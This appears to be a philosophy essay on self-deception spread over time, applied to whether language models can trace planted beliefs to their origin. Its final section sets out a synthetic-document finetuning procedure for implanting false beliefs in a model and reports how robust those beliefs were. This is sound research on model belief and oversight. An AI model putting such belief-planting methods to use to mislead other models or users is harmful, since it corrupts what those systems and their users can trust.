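Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, imagines avoiding an unpleasant meeting a year away by writing the wrong date in his appointment book and relying on his bad memory to forget that he did so. He says that this is "not a pure case of self-deception" because the intention that produced the false belief no longer sustains it by the time he holds it, and because trusting one's own appointment book need not be irrational.

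Both reasons come from Davidson's account of self-deception. A self-deceiver thinks that the evidence favours some claim, and this thought moves her to do something in order to believe the opposite. She must still have the thought once she has succeeded. Davidson's example is Carlos, who has failed his driving test twice and has a discouraging instructor. Carlos can see that he will probably fail again. This is painful, so he dwells on his charm and on knowing the examiner until he believes he will pass. But reality and memory keep threatening this belief, and he keeps protecting it only because he remains aware that the evidence is against him. Like everyone else, Carlos normally believes what his total evidence supports, so he is irrational by his own standards. Davidson explains this by supposing that a boundary in Carlos's mind keeps those standards away from the belief that he will pass.

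If Carlos forgot the failed tests and the instructor's remarks, he could believe he would pass without that belief conflicting with any of his others. Davidson thinks Carlos would then no longer be in a state of self-deception. He objects in the same way to David Pears's suggestion that self-deceivers hide from themselves how they came to hold their beliefs. This would make self-deception a process and not a state, because there might be no moment at which the person was irrational. Davidson adds that even planning the deception need not be irrational. Giving a future self a false belief, like giving one to someone else to spare them distress, may be wrong but isn't necessarily a failure of reason.

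The objection therefore works only if self-deception has to be an irrational state. Davidson is less strict about this than he may seem. He says that someone who hides a belief's origin from himself "has in a clear sense succeeded in deceiving himself", and that his dispute with Pears may be partly about how to describe self-deception. The dynamic paradox is supposed to show that nobody could carry out an intention to deceive themselves, so it concerns the process, and it doesn't matter whether the person ends up irrational. Requiring an irrational state also brings back the divided mind, which the temporal solution was supposed to make unnecessary.

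### A belief that the evidence supports

Brian McLaughlin objects that the later belief is too reasonable to count as self-deception. According to Scott-Kakures, McLaughlin holds that people are self-deceived only if their evidence doesn't warrant what they believe. Sammy, the mathematician who prepared false mementoes for his old age, has photographs, letters and notebooks in his own handwriting, and anyone with that evidence could reasonably believe that he once had many friends. McLaughlin calls such cases "self-induced deception". Sammy caused his own deception, but he isn't self-deceived in the way that a wife is when she misreads clear signs of her husband's affair.

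Mele's work offers some support for this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the conditions he considers sufficient for self-deception, and one is that the person's evidence favours the opposite of what she believes. Mele also has a test, which is roughly whether impartial people with the same evidence would tend to disagree with her. Scott-Kakures notes that Sammy seems to fail it, since anyone who looked through the boxes would probably agree with him. But sufficient conditions need not be necessary, so Mele can still say that Sammy deceived himself.

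*Self-deception as omission* (Gibson, 2020) gives a different reason for requiring that the belief be unjustified. On this account, people often become self-deceived by failing to look into a comforting belief because they want it to be true, although a reasonable look would turn up evidence against it. Suppose a woman has a disease, but a test wrongly shows that she is healthy. Such tests often miss the disease the first time, but repeat tests are reliable. At first she is only misinformed. She becomes self-deceived if she then avoids asking how reliable the test is because she would rather go on thinking that she is well. Gibson argues that nobody has to investigate further than justification requires, so a person with a justified belief can't be self-deceived, even if she is justified only by luck.

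An obvious reply is that successfully deceiving other people also leaves them with warranted beliefs. A competent liar gives his victim good evidence, and we still say she was deceived even though she had good reason to believe him. Scott-Kakures accepts that a defender of intentional self-deception could say the same about Sammy, and treat his warranted belief as a sign of how well the plan worked. McLaughlin could answer that calling someone "self-deceived", unlike calling them "deceived", implies that they handled evidence badly. That may be how people usually use the words. But the dynamic paradox comes from taking self-deception to be like deceiving someone else, and a person who rejects the comparison on this point has less reason to find self-deception paradoxical.

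The later believer's evidence also doesn't always warrant her belief. If Ike thinks there was a one-in-ten chance that he would plant such an entry, he should be only 52 percent confident that he was brilliant, on the figures used earlier. If vanity makes him 75 percent confident, he is more confident than his evidence warrants. Sammy might notice that none of his old friends visits, and not ask why because he enjoys the letters. He would then be self-deceived by Gibson's standard. But his plan as a young man would explain only how he got the belief, and an ordinary wish would explain why he kept it.

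### The missing tension

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Neil Levy with the objection that many cases spread over time lack the "opacity, indirection, and tension" of ordinary self-deception. Roughly, ordinary self-deceivers don't see clearly what they are doing, go about it in roundabout ways and remain uneasy. The trusting wife might change the subject whenever a friend mentions her husband's late nights. Ike sees what he is doing when he forges the diary entry, and he is at ease when he later reads it. If a friend asked about that day's class, he would gladly fetch the diary.

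This describes well how Ike differs from the wife, but the objection also needs the premise that nobody can be self-deceived without such tension. Another of Levy's arguments makes that premise harder to accept. As Gibson reports, Levy doubts that people are usually responsible for their self-deception, because he thinks responsibility requires some doubt about the belief. On accounts that don't make self-deception intentional, he says, people who succeed in deceiving themselves are left in no doubt. If he is right, Ike's lack of doubt doesn't set him apart from them. The objection would have to rest on something else Ike lacks, such as the effort of keeping an unwelcome thought away.

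Gibson disagrees with Levy about responsibility and explains why with a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs ten cents. They may feel no doubt, but they could check the sum and find that the answer is five cents. If people can be responsible for not checking a belief they don't doubt, a self-deceiver doesn't need to feel uneasy. She only needs to have left the matter alone because she liked the answer. Ike may not have done even that, so he would still be an unusual case, though not because of his peace of mind.

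### Iago, Othello and Sammy

Scott-Kakures argues that Sammy does not intentionally do to himself what a deceiver intentionally does to someone else. He doesn't require contrary beliefs, and he doesn't rest his case on the lack of tension or irrationality.

At the end of the story, a volunteer in the care home asks Sammy whether he has many friends, and he says he doesn't remember. The volunteer notices boxes marked "friends" and "travels" and suggests looking inside, and Sammy agrees. By this time he wants to find out what his life was like, not to fool anyone, and he draws a sensible conclusion from what is in the boxes.

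Scott-Kakures compares this with Shakespeare's *Othello*. Iago wants Othello to believe, falsely, that Desdemona is unfaithful, so he arranges the evidence. Othello considers it because he wants to know whether she is unfaithful, and he gets the answer wrong. Iago deceives Othello intentionally, but Othello also deceives himself unintentionally, in the weak sense that he causes himself to have a false belief. People do the same whenever they ask an expert who turns out to be mistaken. Iago couldn't excuse himself by saying that Othello made up his own mind, because Iago's plan relied on Othello doing so.

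In this story, two people have different aims. If Sammy's case has the same structure, he has to play both parts. When he comes to believe that he had many friends, he deceives himself both intentionally, as Iago deceives Othello, and unintentionally, as Othello deceives himself. To show how strange this is, Scott-Kakures imagines a man who stands to gain a great deal if he deceives himself *un*intentionally. The man's best plan would be to leave misleading evidence for himself and examine it later in good faith, which is what Sammy does. So trying to deceive oneself intentionally would be the same as trying to do it unintentionally.

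One answer is that the young Sammy intentionally deceives the old Sammy, who unintentionally deceives himself. Scott-Kakures thinks this treats Sammy as if he really were two agents. It would also leave nothing puzzling, because nobody wonders how a skilful deceiver could get another person to believe something. He prefers to say that Sammy intentionally brings about conditions in which he unintentionally deceives himself.

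The natural reply, that there is no difference, holds in some cases but not all. Someone who intentionally pushes over the first domino in order to knock down the last has intentionally knocked down the last. For a case where the reply fails, Scott-Kakures borrows an example from Mele. Someone offers Ann $10,000 if she offends Bob unintentionally. She knows that she is curt on the telephone when she is busy, so she takes on an absorbing project and hopes that he will call. He does, and because she wants to get back to work, she offends him without noticing. Her plan has worked, but her later reasons have "screened off" her earlier ones, since she was curt because she was busy, and the money explains only why she was busy.

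Scott-Kakures finds the same pattern in an example from Jonathan Bennett. At noon, a man sets up a device that will irresistibly tempt him to close a gate at dusk. Bennett says the man counts as closing the gate because of what he does at dusk. The device has its effect only through his later will. Likewise, Sammy's notebooks have their effect only through his later attempt to learn about his past. Scott-Kakures therefore concludes that Sammy deceives himself when he opens the boxes, and that he does so unintentionally.

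### What can be said for Sammy's plan

Scott-Kakures doesn't object that Sammy stopped supervising the plan, since people who deceive others often do the same. Iago, for example, relies on processes he doesn't control, including Othello's reasoning. So it isn't enough to say that Sammy relied on what Johnston calls autonomous means.

Mele's comparison between Ike and the friends he fooled also applies to Sammy, who could have played the same trick on his elderly father. Everyone would call that intentional deception. Scott-Kakures describes a contrasting case in which a plan succeeds only by accident. A man lies to a woman who would not normally have believed him, but a psychic has just told her that if she hears a seemingly trustworthy person make that claim before midnight, it must be true. She believes the lie because she heard it, but the man hasn't intentionally deceived her, because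 he had no control over how she came to believe it. Sammy did have such control. His later self opened the boxes, trusted their contents and drew the conclusion Sammy had hoped for.

Sammy also doesn't need to be two agents to have two aims, because he has them decades apart. A man who hides his cigarettes in the morning and searches for them in the evening is still one person. Sammy packed the boxes to mislead and opened them to find out the truth, and both acts helped to cause his false belief. Scott-Kakures replies that deceiving oneself is a single causing of a false belief, which can't be both intentional and unintentional. But if Sorensen is right that a deception can be one event with parts at different times, the packing and the opening are both parts of it. The whole can be intentional because of how it began, even though Sammy no longer intended to deceive himself when it ended.

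The examples of Ann and the gate are also less decisive than they look. If Bob found out about the $10,000, he probably wouldn't accept that Ann had offended him by accident. Iago's plot works only through Othello's judgement, just as Sammy's works only through his own. If relying on the victim's judgement meant that Sammy wasn't an intentional deceiver, Iago wouldn't be one either. Scott-Kakures can answer that Othello is a different agent from Iago, but then the argument depends on treating a person's own later judgement differently from someone else's, although a deceiver can rely on either in the same way.

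Even if Scott-Kakures is right, Sammy still meant to acquire a false belief and did so as planned. The dynamic paradox rests on the argument that such a plan must fail because the victim would see through it. Scott-Kakures has a different reason for denying that Sammy intentionally deceives himself, and it applies only because the plan succeeds. His argument counts more against the idea that self-deception is *usually* intentional. Most people have no boxes or trustee, so something else has to make them think their evidence is good enough. He suspects this is the motivated bias Mele describes, which works without any intention to deceive.

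### Forgetting too little or too much

These objections present the temporal solution with a dilemma. If the later self remembers enough to see that her evidence is worthless, she isn't deceived, and the dynamic paradox remains. If she has forgotten the plan completely, she seems to have no more part in it than Othello had in Iago's, and one party has deceived another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a more general complaint by Borge, that theories of self-deception avoid paradox only by giving up something central to the idea of a self or of deception.

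The claim that remembering ruins the trick doesn't depend on any particular view of what makes someone the same person over time. Ike would stop believing his diary entry whether he remembered forging it or heard about the forgery from a friend. The claim does assume that his mind is unified enough at that moment to connect the forgery with the entry, and a boundary of the kind Davidson proposes could prevent him from making that connection. The claim applies only to memories that would discredit the evidence, so Ike can forget enough for the trick to work and still remember most of his life.

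On one reading, the claim that complete forgetting produces two parties means that the later self is literally a different person. This is false if a person lasts as long as her living body, though that view of persons would not help with a series of AI models, where an earlier model induces beliefs in a later one. John Locke's view that a person is the same as far back as her memory reaches seems to imply that the Ike who wrote and the Ike who later reads are different people.

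Thomas Reid objected to Locke with the case of an old general who remembers capturing a flag as a young officer but has forgotten a flogging at school that the officer still remembered. On Locke's view, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general is not the boy. Many philosophers who still explain identity psychologically therefore count chains of overlapping memories, along with lasting intentions and character traits. By that standard, Ike is clearly the same person, since he has forgotten only one afternoon. Sammy, Scott-Kakures's example, is a harder case because his illness may have broken many more of these links. His case is therefore much easier to describe as involving two people than the cases of Ike's diary and the wrong date in the appointment book.

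Scott-Kakures insists that there is only one Sammy, though, and complains that the temporal solution has to treat him as two. This version of the objection assumes that a person survives the forgetting. But it also requires the deceiver and the deceived to be a single agent in a stronger sense: the reasons behind the plan must still be among the person's own reasons when she forms the belief. Someone who thinks that self-deception needs only one person, whose reasons may change over time, can accept that Sammy plays two roles and still say that he deceived himself.

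Davidson comes close to this in discussing a newspaper columnist's claim that Ronald Reagan lied to himself about offering Iran arms in exchange for hostages. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that Reagan made himself forget the deal so that he could sincerely deny it. The earlier Reagan would then have misled investigators by using his future self as a messenger. The later Reagan would not be lying, but Davidson finds little in this to excuse him. It would be unfair to blame another person for a plan he knew nothing about, but it seems fair to blame the later Reagan because he made the plan, whether or not he remembers it.

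## What a trained model keeps of its training

A model trained on false articles about baking cakes at 450°F seems to meet the forgetting condition without forgetting anything, because it never knew of a plan to induce the belief. But training leaves some traces of where a model's beliefs came from, and whether those traces matter depends on who can read them.

### One article, one step

Suppose the training data include an article with the words "Preheat the oven to 450". Training on it goes roughly as follows:

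1. The model processes the words before "450" and gives every possible next token a probability. Say "350" gets 0.6 and "450" gets 0.05.
2. The training program calculates the *loss*, which is higher the less probable the model made the token that actually came next. Here it is $-\ln 0.05$, or about 3.0. The program averages this over all the tokens in the article.
3. It calculates the *gradient*, a list showing how much the loss would change if each weight in the model went up slightly.
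4. It does the same for the other documents in the *batch*, the group it handles together, and moves every weight a tiny amount in the direction that lowers the loss overall.
5. It clears the documents from the computer's memory and loads the next batch.

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, split the change in the fourth step into its exact parts. If $\theta_s$ stands for the weights before step $s$ and $B_s$ for the batch, the new weights are

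$$\theta_{s+1} = \theta_s - \sum_{z \in B_s} u_s^{z} - u_s^{\text{past}} - u_s^{\text{decay}}$$

Each $u_s^{z}$ is one document's share of the change. It is the document's gradient, scaled by the step size and by how large gradients have recently been. The term $u_s^{\text{past}}$ carries over some of the movement from earlier batches, and $u_s^{\text{decay}}$ shrinks all the weights slightly. In Pythia, the family of open models that Eichin and colleagues studied, a batch holds about two million tokens, so a single article has a very small share.

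Training adds together the changes that documents make to a model's weights, and the sum doesn't preserve the individual changes. Suppose a model had only two weights. If one document changed them by (3, −1) and another by (−1, 2), the total change would be (2, 1). Two documents that changed them by (1, 1) and (1, 0) would have the same effect, so nobody could tell from the new weights which pair the developers had used. The final values of a real model's billions of weights can carry statistical clues about the data, but the training program makes no separate entry for any document.

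The author and the purpose are lost even earlier, because an article's gradient depends only on its words and on the weights at the time. Suppose a baker who sincerely believes in hot ovens wrote the article in one training run, and a researcher wrote the same words to plant a false belief in an otherwise identical run. Both runs would end with the same weights, so nobody could tell from the weights which of the two wrote it. The author's name can affect the weights only if it appears in the text, for instance in a byline, and the purpose only if some document mentions it. In practice, planted documents often differ from honest ones in style or number, and these differences affect the weights in the same way whatever the plan behind them.

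Later batches move the same weights, so the article's effect may not last. Eichin and colleagues calculate how much any share $u$ of a step changes the loss on a given passage $x$:

$$\text{change in loss on } x = -\lVert \Phi(x) \rVert \, \lVert u \rVert \cos(\Phi(x), u)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the gradient of the loss on $x$, averaged over the step. The model gets better at predicting $x$ when $u$ and $\Phi(x)$ point in the same direction and worse when they point in opposite directions. When they are at right angles, the cosine is zero and the model predicts $x$ as well as before.

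Researchers simulated training steps at saved stages of Pythia's training and compared passages that the finished model could repeat with passages that it couldn't. The cosine between a passage's own share of the step and its gradient was 0.3 to 0.4 for memorised passages that occur more than five times in the data, about 0.25 for rarer memorised passages, and 0.18 for passages the model hadn't memorised. Other training data tended to work against the frequent passages, which suggests that they survive because they keep recurring in training. For the rare memorised passages, the effect of other data was almost at right angles to the gradient, so it did little to weaken them.

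### Knowledge without an occasion

Psychologists distinguish *episodic memory*, which is memory of particular events one lived through, from *semantic memory*, which is general knowledge that does not depend on remembering when one learned it. Someone can know that Canberra is the capital of Australia, for example, without remembering the geography lesson that taught them so. The knowledge in a model's weights is much closer to semantic memory. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes that knowledge as a lossy, biased compression of the training data.

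People who forget where a belief came from usually knew at the time. Those who learned under hypnosis that heated amethyst turns yellow could have said then who was telling them. While a model processes the baking article, the article is in its context, but nothing there indicates that this is training, which batch this is, or that someone chose the article for a reason. When the step ends, the model therefore has no knowledge of the occasion to lose. It is more like a native speaker who knows that the plural of "foot" is "feet". She picked this up from thousands of remarks that she never took as lessons, so it would be odd to say that she has forgotten being taught it.

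Models forget things in the ordinary sense. *LensLapse* (2026) presents a tool for comparing *checkpoints*, which are copies of a model that developers save during training. In one example, a model's top choice to complete "Water is made of hydrogen and" was "oxygen" at step 8,000, but not at step 143,000. The model lost this fact, but it never had the information that the fact was there by step 8,000. Researchers have that information only because someone kept the checkpoints.

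A model also has limited room for records. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained hundreds of models with up to 1.5 billion weights and estimated that they can store about 3.6 bits per weight. If the same figure holds for OLMo 3 32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, it can store about 115 billion bits. Its developers trained it on about six trillion tokens, or six billion documents if the average document is a thousand tokens long. Giving each document a unique serial number would take 33 bits per document, or about 200 billion bits in total, which is more than the whole model could store. A coarse label, such as early or late, would take only one bit per document. So even if training did favour keeping track of sources, a model could keep only rough information about most of them.

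### Repeating the words

Trained models can reproduce some of their training text word for word. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, tested three models whose developers have published all their training data. They gave the models several kinds of prompt, collected 10,000 outputs for each kind, and searched the training data for every output. When the prompt was the first 50 tokens of a training document, 0.14 to 0.52 percent of outputs were complete copies of training text at least 50 tokens long. When the prompt was an ordinary sentence that didn't occur in the data, the figure was at most 0.03 percent. With no prompt, or a single common word, the models often copied about as much as with document openings, but most of the copied text occurs many times in the training data, such as software licences and templates.

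*Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) applied a stricter test to code, counting a function as memorised only if the model could nearly reproduce it and a comparison model without the same extra training could not. By this test, the models had memorised 0.3 to 1.0 percent of samples.

If a model copies a passage, the text was in its training data, but the copy doesn't show which document the model learned it from. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) points out that a passage from a novel could come from a pirated collection of books or from any of the websites that quote it. Barmina and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tested their search tool on 360 passages. The tool found the document they had taken each passage from for all but three, each of which occurred in more than ten documents.

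An analyst with the training data can also look for the source of a fact that the model paraphrases. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) searched the 97 million web documents used to train a family of small open models for the answers to two sets of questions. They found at least one document that answered the question for 66.2 percent of one set and 70.9 percent of the other. The larger models were more than twice as accurate on questions whose answers appeared in over fifty documents as on those whose answers appeared in five or fewer. The facts a model recalls most accurately therefore tend to have many sources, and it may not have learned a given fact from any single document.

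In all these studies, the researchers found the source by searching the data, not by asking the model. A model that recites the baking article word for word only repeats the claim about 450°F, much as Ike would if he read his diary entry aloud. The recited text would show where the claim came from only if the article mentioned the plan.

Models are also unreliable about whether an answer comes from their training at all. In *Cited but Unused* (2026), models answered questions from passages that researchers had altered so that answers drawn from the models' weights would contradict them. In the four models with more than 1.5 billion weights, 89 to 100 percent of the claims that came from the weights still carried a citation to one of the passages. The models cited passages about as often when they hadn't used them as when they had, which gives no sign that they registered where their answers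 came from. This may partly reflect a habit of adding citations where the format calls for them, since nobody asked the models directly about their sources.

### Early and late

Training also leaves traces of the order in which a model was given its text. Models retain text from late in training slightly better than text from early on, which Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) compare to a palimpsest, a parchment whose erased writing is still faintly visible under the new. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* proposes a way for a developer to use this effect to prove that someone else's model derives from hers. She takes a large sample of her training text, measures the probability the other model assigns to each piece, and checks whether the probabilities rise with the text's position in her training order, which they shouldn't if the other model is unrelated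 to hers.

The correlations were tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but they were clearly detectable with enough text. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models that other people had finetuned from open ones. For all but six, the odds of getting such a strong result by chance were at most about one in a hundred million. They also found strong evidence that the developers of one Pythia model had trained it on a different version of the data than they documented.

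So an outsider can learn something about a model's training that its developers got wrong. But even a correlation of 0.1 means position accounts for only about 1 percent of the variation, too little to date a single document. The test also requires the training data in their original order, which a model doesn't have.

A model's use of language indicates roughly when its training data end. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) estimated this date from the verb tenses that models associate with different years. Across 13 models, the estimates were off by an average of 0.85 years. This method dates the data as a whole and doesn't show when a model acquired any particular belief.

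Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, found a trace of training order that a model might itself be able to detect. They took questions and answers about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a made-up one, so that the model couldn't rely on what it already knew. They divided the people into six groups and trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on one group after another. Then they trained *probes*, simple classifiers that take in a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a text. From the activations for a question about a made-up name, a probe could tell whether the name came from the first group or the last with more than 90 percent accuracy, even for names not used to train the probe. After 30 more passes through all the groups shuffled together, accuracy was still about 63 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

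The trace mostly reflects how recently and how much the model trained on a subject. When the researchers trained it again on one of the earlier groups, that group moved to the most recent position. The trace is much weaker for individual lessons. In a separate test, two training stages covered the same people but asked different questions about them. A probe could identify which stage a question came from only about 60 percent of the time, and not at all after mixed training. The trace is therefore closer to a sense that a subject is familiar than to a memory of learning something about it.

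After extra training on examples labelled with the right answer, the model could also report the stage in words. It named the correct one of two stages for 79.8 percent of names that weren't among those examples. Krasheninnikov and colleagues leave open whether a model could do this without the extra training. Similarly, a phonetician may be able to tell from a speaker's accent where she learned a language, even if the speaker can't hear the accent herself until someone trains her to.

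Even a model with that training would learn little about a single belief. Suppose it learned about 1 percent of the subjects it knows in a late stage, when developers might have planted something, and that it judges the stage correctly 80 percent of the time. Out of 10,000 subjects, it would label 80 of the 100 late ones as late, but also 1,980 of the 9,900 earlier ones. Only about 4 percent of the subjects it labelled late would be late. The trace would be more useful for finding related planted beliefs. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise the possibility that a model that discovers one could use it to identify others from the same session.

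### Trust that leaves no label

A source can affect how strongly a model believes something without leaving any record that the model could later consult. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) showed this in a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights. They trained it on definitions that each matched a made-up name to a famous person, and on questions and answers about those names. Each definition began with one of two meaningless strings of letters, one marking definitions that always agreed with the answers and the other marking definitions that never did.

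The researchers then trained the model on new definitions, some beginning with each string, without giving it answers to check them against. When they questioned it afterwards, it relied more on the definitions that began with the reliable string. It had learned which string was reliable, and this changed how much it learned from new text. The effect was small. When the researchers asked directly who a name stood for, the model did even better on definitions beginning with a string that was new to it than on those beginning with the reliable one. They could not explain this result. The earlier training may have reduced the model's reliance on the unreliable string more than it increased its reliance on the reliable one.

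They then tested whether a probe could tell from the model's activations which string had introduced a made-up name. It could not when the definitions had their usual form, with the string first, but it could when the name came first. A failed probe is only some evidence that the information is missing, but the results suggest that a source's reputation can affect a belief while the model is learning it, without the model keeping a record of the source.

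This differs from the sleeper effect, in which people first discount a message and later stop connecting it with their reason for doing so. The model's distrust weakens the belief from the start, during training, so there is no separate warning to forget. A planted belief may therefore never take hold if the training documents carry marks that the model has learned to distrust. If they carry no such marks, nothing the model has learned about sources will count against the belief later.

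### Teaching a model to name its sources

Developers can give a model a record of its sources by writing one into the training text. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024), Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues note that models are "often oblivious" to where their knowledge came from. They wrote 100,000 short documents of invented biographical facts, each with its own identifier, and trained a model with 1.1 billion weights on them. They then used half of the documents to teach the model to answer questions and name the document behind each answer. They tested it on the other half, whose identifiers had appeared only in the documents themselves.

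When an identifier followed every sentence, the model's first choice was the right document for 47.3 percent of the questions it answered correctly. The identifiers contained parts of people's surnames, which might have revealed the right document, but the figure was still 39.8 percent when the identifiers were random eight-digit numbers. The model could not have got these results by guessing among 100,000 documents.

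An identifier that appeared only once, at the beginning or end of a document, hardly helped. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that the model then connects the identifier with the whole document rather than with any one fact in it. A single identifier at the end did work if the model recited the rest of the document before giving the identifier.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, tried the same approach on real documents. On questions about scientific papers, a model that had trained on papers with their titles added at the end cited the right paper 2.4 percent of the time. When the researchers also trained it on many restatements of each fact and on examples of citing, the figure rose to 32.6 percent. Another of their tests, on newly invented documents, separates having a trace from being able to use it. They gave models different amounts of help and recorded how often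 the first title they named was correct:

| What the model had to go on | Titles added to documents | Same, with more repetition | Trained to cite |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full document | 27.0% | 74.6% | 95.2% |
| Part of the document | 5.8% | 10.6% | 72.8% |
| A question and its correct answer | 8.6% | 6.6% | 66.4% |
| A question and the model's own answer | 7.8% | 6.0% | 54.2% |

With more repetition, a model could name three quarters of the documents when given their full text, so the titles were clearly in its weights. But when given only its own answer, it named the right title 6 percent of the time. When someone asks a model where it got a belief, the model likewise has the belief but not the document.

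Huang and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1, a commercial model from 2025, without training it to cite. Its answers about scientific papers scored 93 out of 100 for accuracy, but it never named the right paper. On questions based on Wikipedia, 23 percent of its citations supported its claims, probably in part because Wikipedia titles are easy to guess from the subject.

A model can learn to name its sources, but only if someone puts source identifiers in the training text and teaches the model to connect them with individual facts. A developer who is planting a belief is unlikely to do either. Even with an identifier, the model could trace the belief only to a document, which might not reveal why it was written.

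### What the model has and lacks

After developers plant a belief in an ordinary pretrained model, the model may still have the evidence for what it believed before, which is at least one of the six things Ike had in mind when he wrote his diary entry. Finetuning it on articles that say to bake cakes at 450°F doesn't necessarily remove what it learned from thousands of genuine recipes. This may help explain why planted beliefs are brittle when they contradict basic knowledge.

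The model cannot recall the training step that induced a belief or reliably name the documents involved. The traces it keeps of the order in which it learned things are too coarse to identify a single lesson, and nobody has shown that a model can report even those without special training. Most of this evidence comes from models much weaker than the best ones of 2026. A more capable model may be able to get more information from the same traces, but it could not recover a detail that never affected the weights.

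The model keeps less of the developers' *intention*. Their reason for choosing an article doesn't enter the calculation that changes the weights, so the same article would have had the same effect if they had chosen it for any other reason. The model can learn of the intention only from text that describes it.

The *fabrication* matters most, because Ike's plan would have failed even if he had remembered only that he made the entry up. Training on a false article changes the weights just as it would if the same words were true, and nothing marks the resulting belief as invented. Learned distrust of certain sources can weaken a belief when it forms, but there is no good evidence that the model can later use that distrust to identify which of its beliefs came from those sources.

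A model's record of the *inducer* is limited to the names that appear in its training text. If an article names a false author, the model has a mistaken record instead of none. The model may also have the general information that a company trained it, but that doesn't identify which of its beliefs the company planted.

An ordinary pretrained model therefore meets the forgetting condition for each of these four items unless someone puts the information into its training text or its context. It may not meet the stronger condition, which also rules out working out the origin from general knowledge. If its training text includes a lot about how developers train models, it may suspect the origin without remembering it.

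### Records outside the weights

Besides the weights and the context, Lin points to external stores such as logs, user profiles and searchable collections of documents. In many products, software around the model searches these stores and copies relevant passages into the context. Some products also keep notes from one conversation to the next.

A record of the planting can reach a model this way without any change to its weights. Suppose a company lets its model search the training log. A user asks how hot the oven should be for a cake, and the search returns an entry explaining that the research team invented the 450°F articles to test whether the model would believe them. The entry gives the model the act, the intention, the fabrication and the inducer. The forgetting condition concerns access to the origin by any route, so it doesn't matter that the model hasn't remembered anything.

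The model might still answer from its weights. In *Cited but Unused*, the four larger models did so for roughly 8 to 20 percent of their claims, even though passages in their context contradicted those claims. But developers who wanted the planted belief to last could not rely on this, so they would have to keep the log out of the model's search results as well as its training data.

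## What happens when a belief is planted in a model and its origin is disclosed

Ike would stop believing that he was brilliant in class if a friend convinced him that the diary entry was forged. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F only because its developers planted the idea can't remember the planting, but its developers can tell it. The reasoning behind the dynamic paradox predicts that the belief should then disappear, as Ike's would. Researchers have tested several versions of this prediction, mostly on beliefs planted by synthetic document finetuning.

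### How to plant a belief

Slocum and colleagues used the following procedure:

1. They chose a false claim and prepared a *universe context*, a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true. One claim was that financial traders unconsciously favour prices that follow Fibonacci ratios. Its universe context credits the discovery to an invented Dr Elena Marconi and cites an invented analysis of 14 million trades.
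2. A language model listed kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles, academic papers and textbooks, and then came up with ideas for particular documents of each kind.
3. The model wrote the documents, then criticised and revised them, partly to remove signs that a machine had written them, such as unfilled placeholders for names.
4. The researchers put the same short tag at the start of every document and added an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these measures, the finetuned model tended to bring up the claim when answering unrelated questions.
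5. They finetuned Llama 3.3 70B, an open model that could already hold a conversation, on 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages.

The synthetic documents averaged about 500 tokens, so the model trained on roughly 20 million tokens about a single claim. Generating the documents cost about $80. Models usually came to believe the claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Models trained only on paraphrases of the universe context did about as well on direct questions about the claim as models trained on more varied documents, but they applied it much less in tasks that didn't mention it.

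None of these documents reveals that anyone invented the claim. Ike's friends didn't know about the deception either, but each had only a doctored diary as evidence. The model has thousands of documents that agree with one another and seem to come from different authors. If it learned that one article was fake, it could still rely on the rest. To lose all its support for the claim, it would have to learn that all 40,000 came from the same plan.

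### How deep the beliefs went

Slocum and colleagues planted 24 false claims, one at a time. Some were about events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries, so nothing the model had learned contradicted them. Others were false versions of earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV tour in 2022. *Subtle* claims were plausible technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air. *Egregious* claims contradicted basic science or history, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square.

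The researchers compared finetuning with two other methods, prompting and direct editing. For prompting, they had a model write 20 persuasive prompts for each claim and used the one that worked best. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, which alters particular weights to link a subject to a new object, for instance the best temperature for baking a cake to 450°F.

Direct editing did badly throughout, often implanting one aspect of a claim without the rest. Prompted and finetuned models both used most of the claims in related tasks. Belief in the false law of gravity affected a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. When asked directly about the claims, the finetuned models gave answers consistent with them about as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English, although all the documents were in English.

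Prompted and finetuned models behaved differently once the planted belief was challenged. When the researchers asked finetuned models to find the error in a passage that repeated the planted claim, the models usually missed it. In four-turn debates with a second model that pointed out contradictions, they mostly kept their position and often tried to persuade the other model with details from the universe context. Prompted models often gave in.

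Egregious claims were the exception. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but correctly called it an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. How well a claim took hold depended heavily on how plausible the model had found it before training. The researchers' measure of plausibility, the probability that the untrained model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions, accounted for about 60 percent of the variation in most of their measures of belief. Bennett's imaginary Credamites had a similar limit, since they could will themselves to believe only things for which they already saw some evidence.

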